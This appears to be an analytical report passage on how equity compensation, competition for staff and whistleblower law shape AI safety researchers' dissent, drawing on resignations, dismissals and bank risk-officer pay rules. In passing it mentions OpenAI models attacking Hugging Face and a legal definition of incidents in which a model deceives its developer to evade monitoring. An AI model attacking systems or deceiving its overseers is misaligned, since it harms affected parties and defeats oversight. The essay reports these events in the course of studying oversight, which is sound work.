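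Coxon left before the vesting cliff, but his is only one case. A colleague with the same doubts who stayed for six months, collected the shares and then quietly resigned would look like anyone else who left. Mills notes that the researchers who earlier resigned from Google and other companies over safety had worked there for years, so their stock had presumably vested. Some of them may have delayed leaving for the money, while others may have taken years to become worried.

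Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon all left Anthropic within about two weeks, less than three months before its stock market listing. By leaving, they gave up any unvested shares. Unvested shares averaged about $16 million per employee at the listing price, though these three may have held much less. Even so, their departures show that a listing on this scale doesn't retain everyone.

Factors other than money also delay criticism. Zarkesh left in late August but did not publish *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) until November 26. He explains in the letter that he spent those months talking to hundreds of people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and that his doubts grew stronger as he did so. He had not recognised how much his own reasoning was motivated until he left.

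Zarkesh attributes this to the kind of people Anthropic selects, not to his pay. He thinks they are altruistic and find it painful to consider that their work may do harm, so they have a reason to think badly of their competitors. Anthropic's contribution to the race is easier to justify if OpenAI is reckless and Anthropic has to stay ahead of it than if OpenAI shares many of Anthropic's concerns. Coxon similarly told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

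If Zarkesh is right, hiring people for their commitment to the mission can make a company's staff less independent. Someone who joined for the money could admit that the company was doing harm without changing their opinion of themselves. Anthropic's culture interview would not detect this problem, and might make it worse by selecting the people who care most about the mission.

Kokotajlo puts more weight on incentives. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what most people there think and what they stand to gain, so it is not surprising that people at each company conclude that theirs should win the race. The two explanations are compatible, since an employee who owns a lot of shares and sees herself as altruistic has two reasons to believe that the company is good for the world, and she may not be able to tell which one convinced her.

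In his letter, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with publishing valuable safety research, bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. He is not hostile to the company, and would probably have left these points out if he had written only to do damage.

### Whether wealth makes leaving affordable

Readers of Robinson's essay raised the opposite possibility, that people criticise AI companies once they are rich enough to do so. 爱范儿 reports that one reader said researchers tend to find a moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work, and suggested that anyone who publishes a resignation letter of this kind should have to disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold.

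This complaint is about hypocrisy, but if true, it would also be good news for anyone who wants safety staff to speak out. If wealth gives people the freedom to object, as the theory of diminishing value suggests, companies could create more critics by letting staff sell their vested shares early. A warning may also be just as accurate when the person giving it is rich.

Several safety researchers who left had probably earned enough to make giving up further pay easier. Coxon had worked at OpenAI for about three years, so he could give up an Anthropic grant more easily than a recent graduate could. Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, long enough for most of an initial grant to vest. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, and any stock he received then has probably multiplied in value. Nobody has published what Robinson or Zarkesh own, so their wealth is a guess based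 on how long they worked at those companies.

Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company." If researchers need roughly that long to save enough to leave comfortably, most of OpenAI's current staff have not worked there long enough. An average award of $1.5 million a year suggests that many could save enough sooner, provided they can sell their equity.

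Kokotajlo's case does not fit well with the idea that savings make such a decision financially easy, because by his own account he expected to give up most of his family's wealth. The remaining 15% may still have been enough to live on, and he could expect to find other work, but a person who cared mainly about financial security would have signed the non-disparagement agreement.

The two effects of equity are hard for outsiders to separate, because both would lead employees to stay for several years, then leave and criticise their employer. If Robinson spoke in his fourth year, unvested equity may have kept him quiet until then, or vested equity may have given him the financial freedom to speak.

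Only the cases of Coxon and Kokotajlo help separate the effect of existing wealth from the effect of unvested equity. Coxon left before his new equity vested but had savings from an earlier job, which suggests that existing wealth mattered more to his decision. Kokotajlo put his existing wealth at risk, which suggests that for some people neither effect is decisive. Both were unusual enough to make the news, so they may not resemble their colleagues.

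A better comparison would be between people who left in the same month with similar doubts, some of whom had recently sold shares in a tender offer and some of whom had joined too late to take part. If those who had sold spoke out more often, that would be evidence that wealth frees people to speak. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because people also sell for reasons of conscience, as the former employee did when they sold all their OpenAI equity because of METR's work.

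### Moves to rival companies

Several of the best-known departing researchers joined a competitor. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon had made the same move a few months before he resigned. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary when safety-minded staff left OpenAI. Former OpenAI executives had founded Anthropic for similar reasons.

Competition for researchers makes it easier to leave a company over safety, since a rival can replace the lost equity and provide an equally advanced model to study. Leike could leave OpenAI and keep working on alignment at another frontier company, and the competition for staff gave him a strong position. OpenAI also had a reason to treat its remaining safety researchers better, since its closest competitor was eager to hire them.

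A researcher who moves to a rival usually receives equity there, and then has a financial interest in criticising the old employer and staying quiet about the new one. The criticism may still be right. Leike criticised OpenAI before he had announced his next job, and Coxon later criticised Anthropic as well. But we should expect more warnings about companies that researchers leave than about companies that hire them. Fortune noted in September 2026 that most earlier public criticism from departing researchers had concerned OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided it.

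Anthropic may have avoided criticism because it behaved better, but it also had fewer leavers who could have complained. Zarkesh points out that few people leave the company, which agrees with the earlier estimate from Zeki's figures that OpenAI loses staff at about three times Anthropic's rate. If the two companies were the same size and the same fraction of leavers spoke out, OpenAI would have about three public critics for each one from Anthropic, even if their staff were equally worried.

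Of the seven people in the table, only Benton is recorded as going straight to an organisation that evaluates frontier companies from outside, and he has no new shares to protect there.

### People who left without saying why

Public resignations don't show how many other people had the same concerns and kept quiet. Two companies might each have five public resignations over safety in a year, while five other worried researchers kept quiet at one company and 95 did at the other. Pay could have had almost no effect at the first company and a very large effect at the second, but outsiders couldn't tell this from the resignations alone.

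OpenAI's departures in 2024 show how many researchers can leave without a publicly reported reason. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the number of people working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. Goldman names ten others who left, including Leike and Sutskever, but quotes only Leike's reason for leaving. Kokotajlo suspected that others shared his concerns and described them as "individually giving up", but said he could not speak for all of them. Some may have left because they had better offers.

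OpenAI's old exit agreement made former employees' silence even harder to interpret, because people who had signed it could not say that they had. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to work around this by asking former employees whether they were free to criticise the company. Some had signed the agreement and later been released, and one had left before any equity vested, so had none to lose. A former employee who didn't answer might still have been under the agreement, might have had no complaint, or might not have wanted to discuss it.

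Researchers can also speak publicly about leaving without giving a reason. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril." CNN (2026) reported that he made only vague references to the company and did not say why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, which could refer to Anthropic, the whole industry or himself. Anyone counting public resignations would have to decide whether to include him.

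The letters that do give reasons influenced one another. Benton wrote sooner because of Coxon, and Zarkesh said that recent events had made him feel compelled to speak. Five public departures in a few months are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if all five people had reached the same conclusion separately. The departures may also mean that more people had been ready to speak than anyone knew, and that Coxon's letter, which cost him his Anthropic shares, made it easier for the next person to publish one.

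## Case reports of dissent by researchers who stayed

A researcher who disagrees with her employer can stay and use the threat of leaving. Curi (2026) argued in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of elite researchers has "enormous leverage" over the frontier companies, which need them to build better models and can't easily replace them. The bidding for researchers in 2025 also got them favourable vesting schedules, so they lose less by leaving. Their employers mostly let them write what they like on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

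If this is right, extreme competition for staff makes at least some researchers more independent. But a threat to leave works only if they have somewhere better to go. An OpenAI researcher who dislikes her company's politics can move to Anthropic, which may replace most of her equity. Someone who objects to the race itself has no such option, because every frontier company is in it. We should therefore expect staff to win more arguments about issues where the companies differ than about how fast to develop AI.

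### Greg Brockman's cancelled donation

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, uses reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal to explain why the group never got the other $25 million it expected. In February 2026 the group said the money would arrive by the end of March, but it had not arrived by the end of June. That month, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more.

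The message OpenAI's president sent to staff is fairly good evidence that they influenced him. Employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and he mentioned the donation's effect on them when he told them he was stopping. He never announced the decision publicly, so he was not trying to impress voters or journalists. Lovely (2026) used internal Slack messages to reach the conclusion in the title of *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

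Other explanations are possible. The payment was already more than two months late when Brockman wrote, and in a May interview he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. OpenAI was also distancing itself from the group. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for employees on June 1, according to Lovely, and ten days before Brockman's message the company published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. That post may also have been a response to staff pressure, or to bad publicity.

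A rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision to withhold the money, though it had an interest in claiming a victory. Some OpenAI employees pledged a combined $200,000 or slightly more to the group in July, too late to have influenced Brockman's June message. The pledges amount to about 1% of what he withheld, so if these employees' complaints did change his mind, the complaints affected far more political money than the pledges did.

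Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found a similar split in employees' political donations. This makes these employees' threats to leave more believable, because OpenAI's closest competitor for researchers is also closer to their politics.

This concession was easy to make, though. Brockman saved $25 million, OpenAI lost no revenue, and Leading the Future still had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A concession that delayed a profitable model would be much better evidence of researchers' power. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, but nothing in the public account suggests that they threatened to leave.

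### State bills and Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon

Curi reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. A spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside OpenAI but said its policy positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology.

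These explanations overlap, because executives learn what the technology can do largely from researchers. A researcher who changes company policy by showing her managers a frightening test result has persuaded them, and she could have done so on a modest salary if they were willing to listen. Crediting pay competition would require evidence that executives gave way because they feared losing people. The investor's remark is the only such evidence in Curi's article, and it comes from one unnamed person.

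People close to the companies told Curi that executives also changed position in response to a political backlash and scrutiny of safety incidents. Once some regulation seemed inevitable, the companies tried to shape it. A last-minute endorsement fits this explanation well, because by then a company can usually tell whether a bill will pass, but it also fits staff pressure that took months to work. If OpenAI and a company whose researchers had been quieter changed position on the same bills at about the same time, staff pressure probably made little difference.

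There is less evidence about Anthropic. Curi reports that researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials earlier in 2026, but doesn't describe what they did. Anthropic's leaders had already refused to let the military use its technology without limits, so it is hard to know what effect the researchers had. An executive may also find it useful to tell the other side that staff would never accept a demand, whether or not anyone would resign.

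Some people in Washington believe the researchers are powerful and resent it. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official, however, called OpenAI an incredible partner and pointed to an accord it had signed with the president. The first source may have been blaming researchers for decisions executives made for other reasons.

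In all these examples, executives gave way or at least had to take notice. Reporters have less reason to write about a complaint that a manager ignored, so the examples can't show how often dissent succeeds.

### The petition on pacing AI

*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition from late July 2026, is the largest public action by current staff. It soon had signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier companies. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" this automation. It does not call for an immediate pause.

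The petition's signers include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it does not look like a staff rebellion. Of the first 20 people listed, 12 are founders, chief officers, chief scientists or vice-presidents, although the page puts well-known people first and most of the other signers must be more junior. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the official accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI supported the petition within about a day of its launch.

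An Anthropic researcher who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive. She also risked little money, because the petition calls for government action and does not require her employer to give up anything on its own. Seventy-six signers added personal comments, some blunt. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion." But he blamed the race in general and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise or hiding a danger.

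For Meta's staff, signing was closer to dissent. Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the petition on the day Meta's rivals backed it, arguing that centralised regulation and predictions of AI doom were more dangerous. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed it and left a comment warning of "unprecedented social and safety risks." Zhao could evidently take a public position that Zuckerberg rejected. But Meta had made some of the largest pay offers of 2025, so it presumably cared a great deal about keeping researchers, and Zuckerberg still did not adopt the signatories' view. Being hard to replace may protect a senior researcher who disagrees without giving that person much control over company policy.

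It is also unclear whether the petition changed the other companies' positions. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face shortly before the petition appeared, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had already proposed an American-led international body that could slow the industry down if necessary. According to Huxiu, some critics suspected the leading companies of using regulation to change the rules in their own favour. On that view, the executives were using their researchers' names, and the researchers had no power over them. The suspicion is hard to test because a company would endorse the petition whether it sincerely wanted regulation or wanted an advantage from it.

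### Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic

Large equity holdings do not stop everyone from dissenting. Curi reports that several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. This took more courage than signing a petition alongside the chief executive, because the company was about two months from its stock market listing and anyone with unvested shares had a lot to lose.

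But the first person to speak usually takes the biggest risk. Coxon's posts had already spread widely, so a colleague's agreement was unlikely to reduce Anthropic's value much further, and dismissing several people for agreeing with him would have drawn more attention to the posts. In the earlier formula for the cost of dissent, both the chance of dismissal, p, and the fall in the share price, d, were probably small. The subject also reduced the risk, because Anthropic's leaders often warn about the dangers of AI themselves. An employee who repeats that warning takes less risk than one who says Anthropic should not release its next model.

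### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A week later, the researchers published a letter they had sent to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) covers the letter and the company's answer.

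OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and wrote on X that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

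Korbak gave the most specific account. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its "near-term interests".

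NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called OpenAI's reasons pretexts. They also feared that the company might go back on a recent safety commitment, but OpenAI denied this. In a letter, they urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. A researcher who helps an outside investigator has to decide many times a day what the investigator needs to know. She may share something she thinks is plainly relevant but a company lawyer thinks is plainly secret. OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, such as security details that could help an attacker. An outsider would need to read the messages to METR and the policy those messages allegedly broke to judge whether dismissal was fair, and would want to know how OpenAI treats capabilities researchers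 who make similar mistakes. Without that information, the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punishes people for raising safety concerns.

Dismissals can also discourage other staff from dissenting. The three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed said that its communications about their departure had made people there less willing to disagree openly. They were about 1.5% of OpenAI's safety staff, who reportedly number about 200. The risk would seem much higher for staff whose jobs involve sharing information with outsiders, because far fewer than 200 people can have such jobs.

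The stated reason for a dismissal also affects how much money the researcher loses. The researcher in the earlier example had $6 million in unvested shares, $4 million of which a rival would replace. If she now thinks that working closely with METR brings a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss of unvested equity is 0.1 × ($6m − $4m), or $200,000. But rivals may hesitate to hire someone accused of mishandling secrets, and if none will replace any of her shares, her expected loss is $600,000. Such an accusation can therefore remove much of the protection that competition between employers gives her, even if she did nothing wrong.

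### Which researchers have bargaining power

Curi's argument is about the most sought-after researchers, but the people OpenAI dismissed worked on safety. This is roughly what the theory of superstar pay would predict, because a company pays most to keep people whose departure would slow the development of its models. A safety researcher who finds problems is worth less to the company than to the public.

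A hypothetical example shows how much replacement costs matter. Suppose a company expects to gain $40 million from a policy, and each researcher who objects to it becomes ten percentage points more likely to resign if it continues. If replacing a leading model builder costs $20 million, including the delay, each one who objects adds $2 million to the policy's expected cost, and 20 objectors would be enough to make the company drop it. If replacing a safety researcher costs $1 million, each objector adds only $100,000, and the company would not drop the policy until 400 objected, which is about twice the number of safety staff at OpenAI.

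Some safety researchers are much harder to replace, because experienced leaders are scarce and frontier companies compete for them. A company also needs credible safety staff to satisfy regulators and customers, and a public resignation could cost it far more than a new hire. But this leverage depends on people outside the company noticing, whereas a capabilities researcher can cause a delay simply by moving to a rival.

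The named people do not divide clearly into two groups. Coxon was not on a safety team, but after four months at Anthropic he was hardly senior. The petition's signers include Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment work at Google, and the people who lead model development at Google's competitors. Brockman's critics and the employees who lobbied OpenAI over state bills are mostly unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell how many were stars and how many were ordinary staff. Chan describes what Balesni and Korbak worked on, but not how senior the three were or what they earned.

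Safety staff might gain more from high pay for capabilities researchers than from higher pay for themselves, if those researchers are willing to defend them. A model builder worth $20 million to the company could refuse to work on a launch until a safety reviewer has finished. But according to the theory of promotion contests, she has a reason not to, since the delay may hurt her own chances of promotion. The episodes above offer some hope that she might refuse anyway, because many model builders signed the petition and Coxon put safety ahead of his shares. However, none of those episodes involved a star researcher threatening to leave to protect a safety colleague.

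Researchers who are hard to replace could also use their power against safety work. They are in a strong position to demand fewer restrictions on their experiments or a larger share of the company's computing power. Newspapers would be less likely to report such a dispute than a public letter about the future of humanity.

### Bargaining power when AI does more of the research

Axios reported that some researchers expect their expertise to command a premium for only a limited time, because AI may eventually do more of the work of improving models. If a company can run another copy of a model instead of hiring a replacement, it has less to fear from a resignation. A researcher who plans to wait until the danger is serious before objecting could find that the company no longer needs her.

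Researchers' influence may not decline steadily. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of a research team's work, but a few people still choose the questions and judge the results. A company that depended on 1,000 researchers might depend on 100, each directing many times as much work. By the logic of superstar pay, those 100 could become more valuable, while the other 900 would lose most of their influence. Full automation would end the influence of the 100 as well.

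For safety staff, much depends on who checks the AI's work. Companies might keep people in that role after automating other research, because a model that is hard to trust can't be relied on to assess its own safety. But a company could automate the checks too, and OpenAI already uses AI investigators for the first review of suspicious activity. A human reviewer would stay independent only if the company needed her approval and could not replace her with someone more agreeable.

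Researchers who expect to lose bargaining power have a reason to use it now, but also a reason to stay quiet for a year or two, collect their shares and become rich before their skills lose value. The petition's signers asked for a way to slow the automation of AI research, which would incidentally protect their jobs. That does not make their warning wrong, and many of them already have enough money to stop working.

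## Evidence on ways to protect safety staff from pay pressure

Researchers' bargaining power may not last, so safety staff need protection that doesn't depend on being hard to replace. Since the 2008 financial crisis, banks have tried to give their risk officers similar protection. Traders and lenders make money by taking risks, and risk officers are supposed to stop them when the risks get too large. A risk officer whose bonus comes out of the trading desk's profits reduces her own pay each time she blocks a profitable trade.

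### Pay rules for control staff in banks

In April 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, a group of central banks, regulators and finance ministries that became the Financial Stability Board that month, published its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. Under one principle, banks should give control staff independence and real authority, pay them in a way that doesn't depend on the business areas they check, and pay them enough to reflect the importance of the job. In standards it added in September 2009, the Board told banks to judge these staff mainly on how well they do their control work.

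A bank has many businesses, so it can separate a risk officer's bonus from the results of the desk she oversees. A frontier AI company would find this harder because its value depends almost entirely on its models. A safety researcher paid in shares therefore has a financial stake in the models she tests, whichever team she is on.

The 2009 standards also told banks to hold back a large part of the bonuses of senior executives and major risk-takers, such as 40% to 60%, for at least three years, and to cancel it if results turned out badly. This restrains traders because their bad bets may come to light before the bonus is paid. But it would give a safety researcher a reason to keep quiet, because the company could still cancel her pay. OpenAI's old exit agreements gave departing employees the same reason to keep quiet.

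In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) tested whether banks with powerful risk officers tend to be safer. They used the filings of large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 to build an index of each bank's risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the bank's five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The experience and activity of the board's risk committee also counted.

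Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst days of the year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Careful banks may choose strong risk officers, which makes it hard to tell whether the officers themselves reduce losses. Suppose a near miss frightens a bank's board, which appoints a powerful risk officer and also tells the lenders to stop buying risky mortgages. The bank's score would go up and its losses would go down, even if the officer contributed nothing. Comparing each bank with its own past removes lasting differences, such as a cautious culture, but not a change of mind that affects both the score and the losses.

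Even if the effect is real, it supports only part of the 2009 principle. The index measured the risk officer's rank and pay relative to the chief executive, but not whether her bonus was separate from the profits of the business she checked. So the study is better evidence for giving a head of safety high standing than for changing the form of her pay. OpenAI's decision in July 2026 to put one vice-president over both research and safety is hard to judge by this standard, because it put safety under someone who was senior but less independent.

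### Rating analysts and their next employers

A person who checks a company may also be considering a job there. Credit-rating analysts judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and those companies sometimes hire them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings of their future employers with another agency's ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not those of other companies they rated.

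This is stronger evidence than the bank study because the second agency's rating is a rough benchmark for what the rating should have been, and the analyst's other ratings show that she wasn't generous to every company. She might have sincerely admired the company and wanted to work there for that reason, but her ratings of it also became less informative compared with market measures of its credit quality.

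The hope of a better job can also improve people's work. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate rating analysts. An AI evaluator who wants to join a frontier company may therefore work carefully in general but still judge that company leniently.

### Three changes to a safety researcher's pay

The researcher in the earlier example, who has $6 million in unvested shares, expects a public warning to cost her $2.08 million. Only $80,000 of that comes from the fall in the share price.

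Suppose the company instead pays her in a fund of other companies' shares, with the same vesting schedule and the same right to cancel. Her pay would no longer depend on her employer's share price, but a warning would still cost her $2 million. The change would mainly affect her beliefs, since she would have less reason to persuade herself that a release is safe.

Paying Ana in monthly cash instead of stock would free her much more. She would have no unvested pay to lose, and the company couldn't easily recover money she had already banked. But she would also have less reason to stay, and she might leave in the middle of a project. Paying 200 safety staff OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million in cash would cost $300 million a year, a little over 2% of the revenue implied by its 2025 figures. Staff might also refuse cash because they would miss out on any rise in the stock price. Ana's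 grant was worth $400,000 when she signed and eventually brought her about $1.55 million, so taking the cash would have cost her about $1.15 million. A researcher with no shares would also lose the financial reason to prevent an accident that would hurt the company.

Protected vesting would let a dismissed safety researcher keep earning her shares as if she had stayed. It would save the researcher in the example $1 million, or $3 million if no rival would replace any of the shares she would otherwise lose. It would also be cheap for the company, since one that dismissed three such people a year would give up $18 million in shares that it would otherwise have got back.

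A contract that protects vesting after dismissal would exclude misconduct, because no company would agree to keep paying someone it had dismissed for theft. OpenAI gave mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026. An ordinary misconduct exception would have left them with nothing unless a neutral arbitrator decided whether that reason was genuine. Protected vesting also gives researchers who want to leave an incentive to get themselves dismissed, since a researcher who would lose $6 million by resigning would keep it if she were dismissed. Limiting the protection to one year's vesting would weaken that incentive, but it would also protect researchers less.

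Equal pay for safety and capabilities staff would help a safety team keep people and raise its members' standing, which the bank study measured. It would also reduce the financial incentive to move to a capabilities team. If the gap were $1 million a year (an invented figure, since nobody outside knows the real one), closing it for 200 people would cost $200 million a year. The company would then have to decide whether to match each exceptional offer to a model builder for someone in safety, and it might respond by hiring fewer safety staff.

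Equal pay would make dissent more expensive if the extra pay came as equity on the usual terms. If all of the researcher's holdings grew by half, and the odds and the share a rival would replace stayed the same, the cost of her warning would rise to $3.12 million.

| Change | Cost of her warning | Yearly cost to the company | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $2.08m | | |
| Deferred fund of other companies' shares | $2.00m | Up to $300m to buy the fund | Less reason to prevent accidents |
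| All pay in immediate cash | Close to $0, apart from lost salary | $300m in cash | Easier to leave mid-project |
| Protected vesting | $1.08m | $18m | Disputes over misconduct |
| Equal pay, with 50% more equity | $3.12m | $200m | Fewer safety posts |

These calculations use made-up holdings, and no frontier company seems to have publicly tested any of these measures. Still, protected vesting looks like the best value by a wide margin. Equal pay would work better if it were combined with protected vesting, or if the company paid the difference in cash.

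### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in giving the most protection to people who work on safety. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not prevent a "covered employee" from reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish her for doing so. She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

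So California does cover conduct that is dangerous but lawful, though the protection is narrow. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear exactly who qualifies. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of SB 53 itself. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, so an engineer who builds monitoring tools might count, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably would not.

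The bill does not protect contractors. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The list of people a researcher may tell also excludes journalists, the public and outside evaluators. Robinson's essay in The Atlantic would not have qualified as a protected report, nor would conversations with METR like the ones Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him for. A researcher may also struggle to show a "specific and substantial danger" if her colleagues think harm is far less likely than she does.

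SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its response and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that officers or directors accused in a report don't receive the summary. Events in this industry can move faster than quarterly summaries. For example, less than two months passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the news that it was holding back a later version.

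The law doesn't mention equity. A company that cancelled a researcher's vested shares because she had gone to the attorney general would almost certainly be retaliating, and it couldn't use a contract to stop her from going. But she would have to sue and show why the company acted. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a court may award legal fees to an employee who wins, which helps someone whose wealth is all in shares she can't sell. If the company dismissed her and she forfeited unvested shares, she would have to claim their value as part of her loss, and the two sides could argue for years about what they would have been worth.

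The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure broke no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. Lawyers would presumably argue about whether lost pay includes stock, which makes up most of many AI researchers' compensation.

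From August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the EU AI Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees, including those who go public if there is an imminent danger or if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. The report must concern a breach of the rules or conduct that defeats their purpose. A reckless release could well be a breach, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive promises compensation for financial loss but doesn't mention shares, and it probably does little for a researcher employed in San Francisco.

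| | California's SB 53 | Proposed US act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Not law | In force |
| Dangerous but lawful conduct | Covered for staff who handle catastrophic risk | Covered | Covered only if it defeats the purpose of the rules |
| Contractors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Going to the press | No | No | In limited cases |
| Equity named in the text | No | No | No |

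### Cash awards for reporting

None of these laws pays people for reporting. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office do so, at a rate close to that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties. The Commission's programme recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. The high rate of employee whistleblowing in US health care remains the best evidence that awards work.

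Money doesn't seem to drive out conscience. Beri and Baker cite a study of whistleblowers in the drug industry who stood to collect 15% to 25% of what the government recovered, and who nevertheless named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. (They would hardly have named greed.)

In AI, the first obstacle is the size of the awards. If California paid out 30% of its maximum $1 million penalty, the award would be $300,000, about a seventh of the $2.08 million that the researcher in the example expects to lose. The penalty would have to be nearly $7 million for a 30% award to cover her loss, or $21 million for a 10% award, and higher still if she wasn't certain to win. Awards in the EU could be far larger, because it can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million,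 and a 10% award would be $60 million, enough to cover nearly anyone's losses.

The second obstacle, that awards are paid out of penalties, is harder to remove. People who report legal conduct get no award, and many of the decisions that worry safety researchers are legal. Awards also tend to be larger after a disaster than before one, because penalties tend to grow with the damage. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for any warning that experts later judged well founded, but it would need experts whom both sides trusted, and many people would submit weak warnings in the hope of being paid.

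Protection from retaliation may matter to more people than awards do. Organisations retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases, and fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40%. Beri and Baker suggest letting people report through a lawyer or an anonymous website. That would help a safety researcher less than an employee of a bank with 50,000 staff, because if only five people ran the test that found a danger, anyone who reads an anonymous report of the results can narrow the likely authors to those five.

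### Official dissent channels

Some US government agencies give employees formal channels for disagreement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines several of these channels as models for a possible government project to build very advanced AI. It distinguishes channels that only let employees inform leaders of a disagreement from those meant to resolve it. Agencies tend to use the second kind for technical disputes, so that kind would suit a dispute about whether a model is safe.

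Hastings-Woodhouse's best example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An engineer there who thinks a safety decision is wrong can take it to a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the engineer's chain of command. In her proposed version for AI, a surrogate could argue the case to keep the engineer anonymous, and the engineer could appeal a loss. SB 53's internal process requires that directors hear about a report, but it doesn't require anyone to resolve it.

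The evidence that such channels work is mixed. Most agencies forbid retaliation against people who use them, but it has sometimes happened, and fear of it has often deterred people. The US office that protects federal whistleblowers calls the legal safeguards for people who use the channels "untested". It would help to know how often the panels side with dissenters and how dissenters' careers go afterwards.

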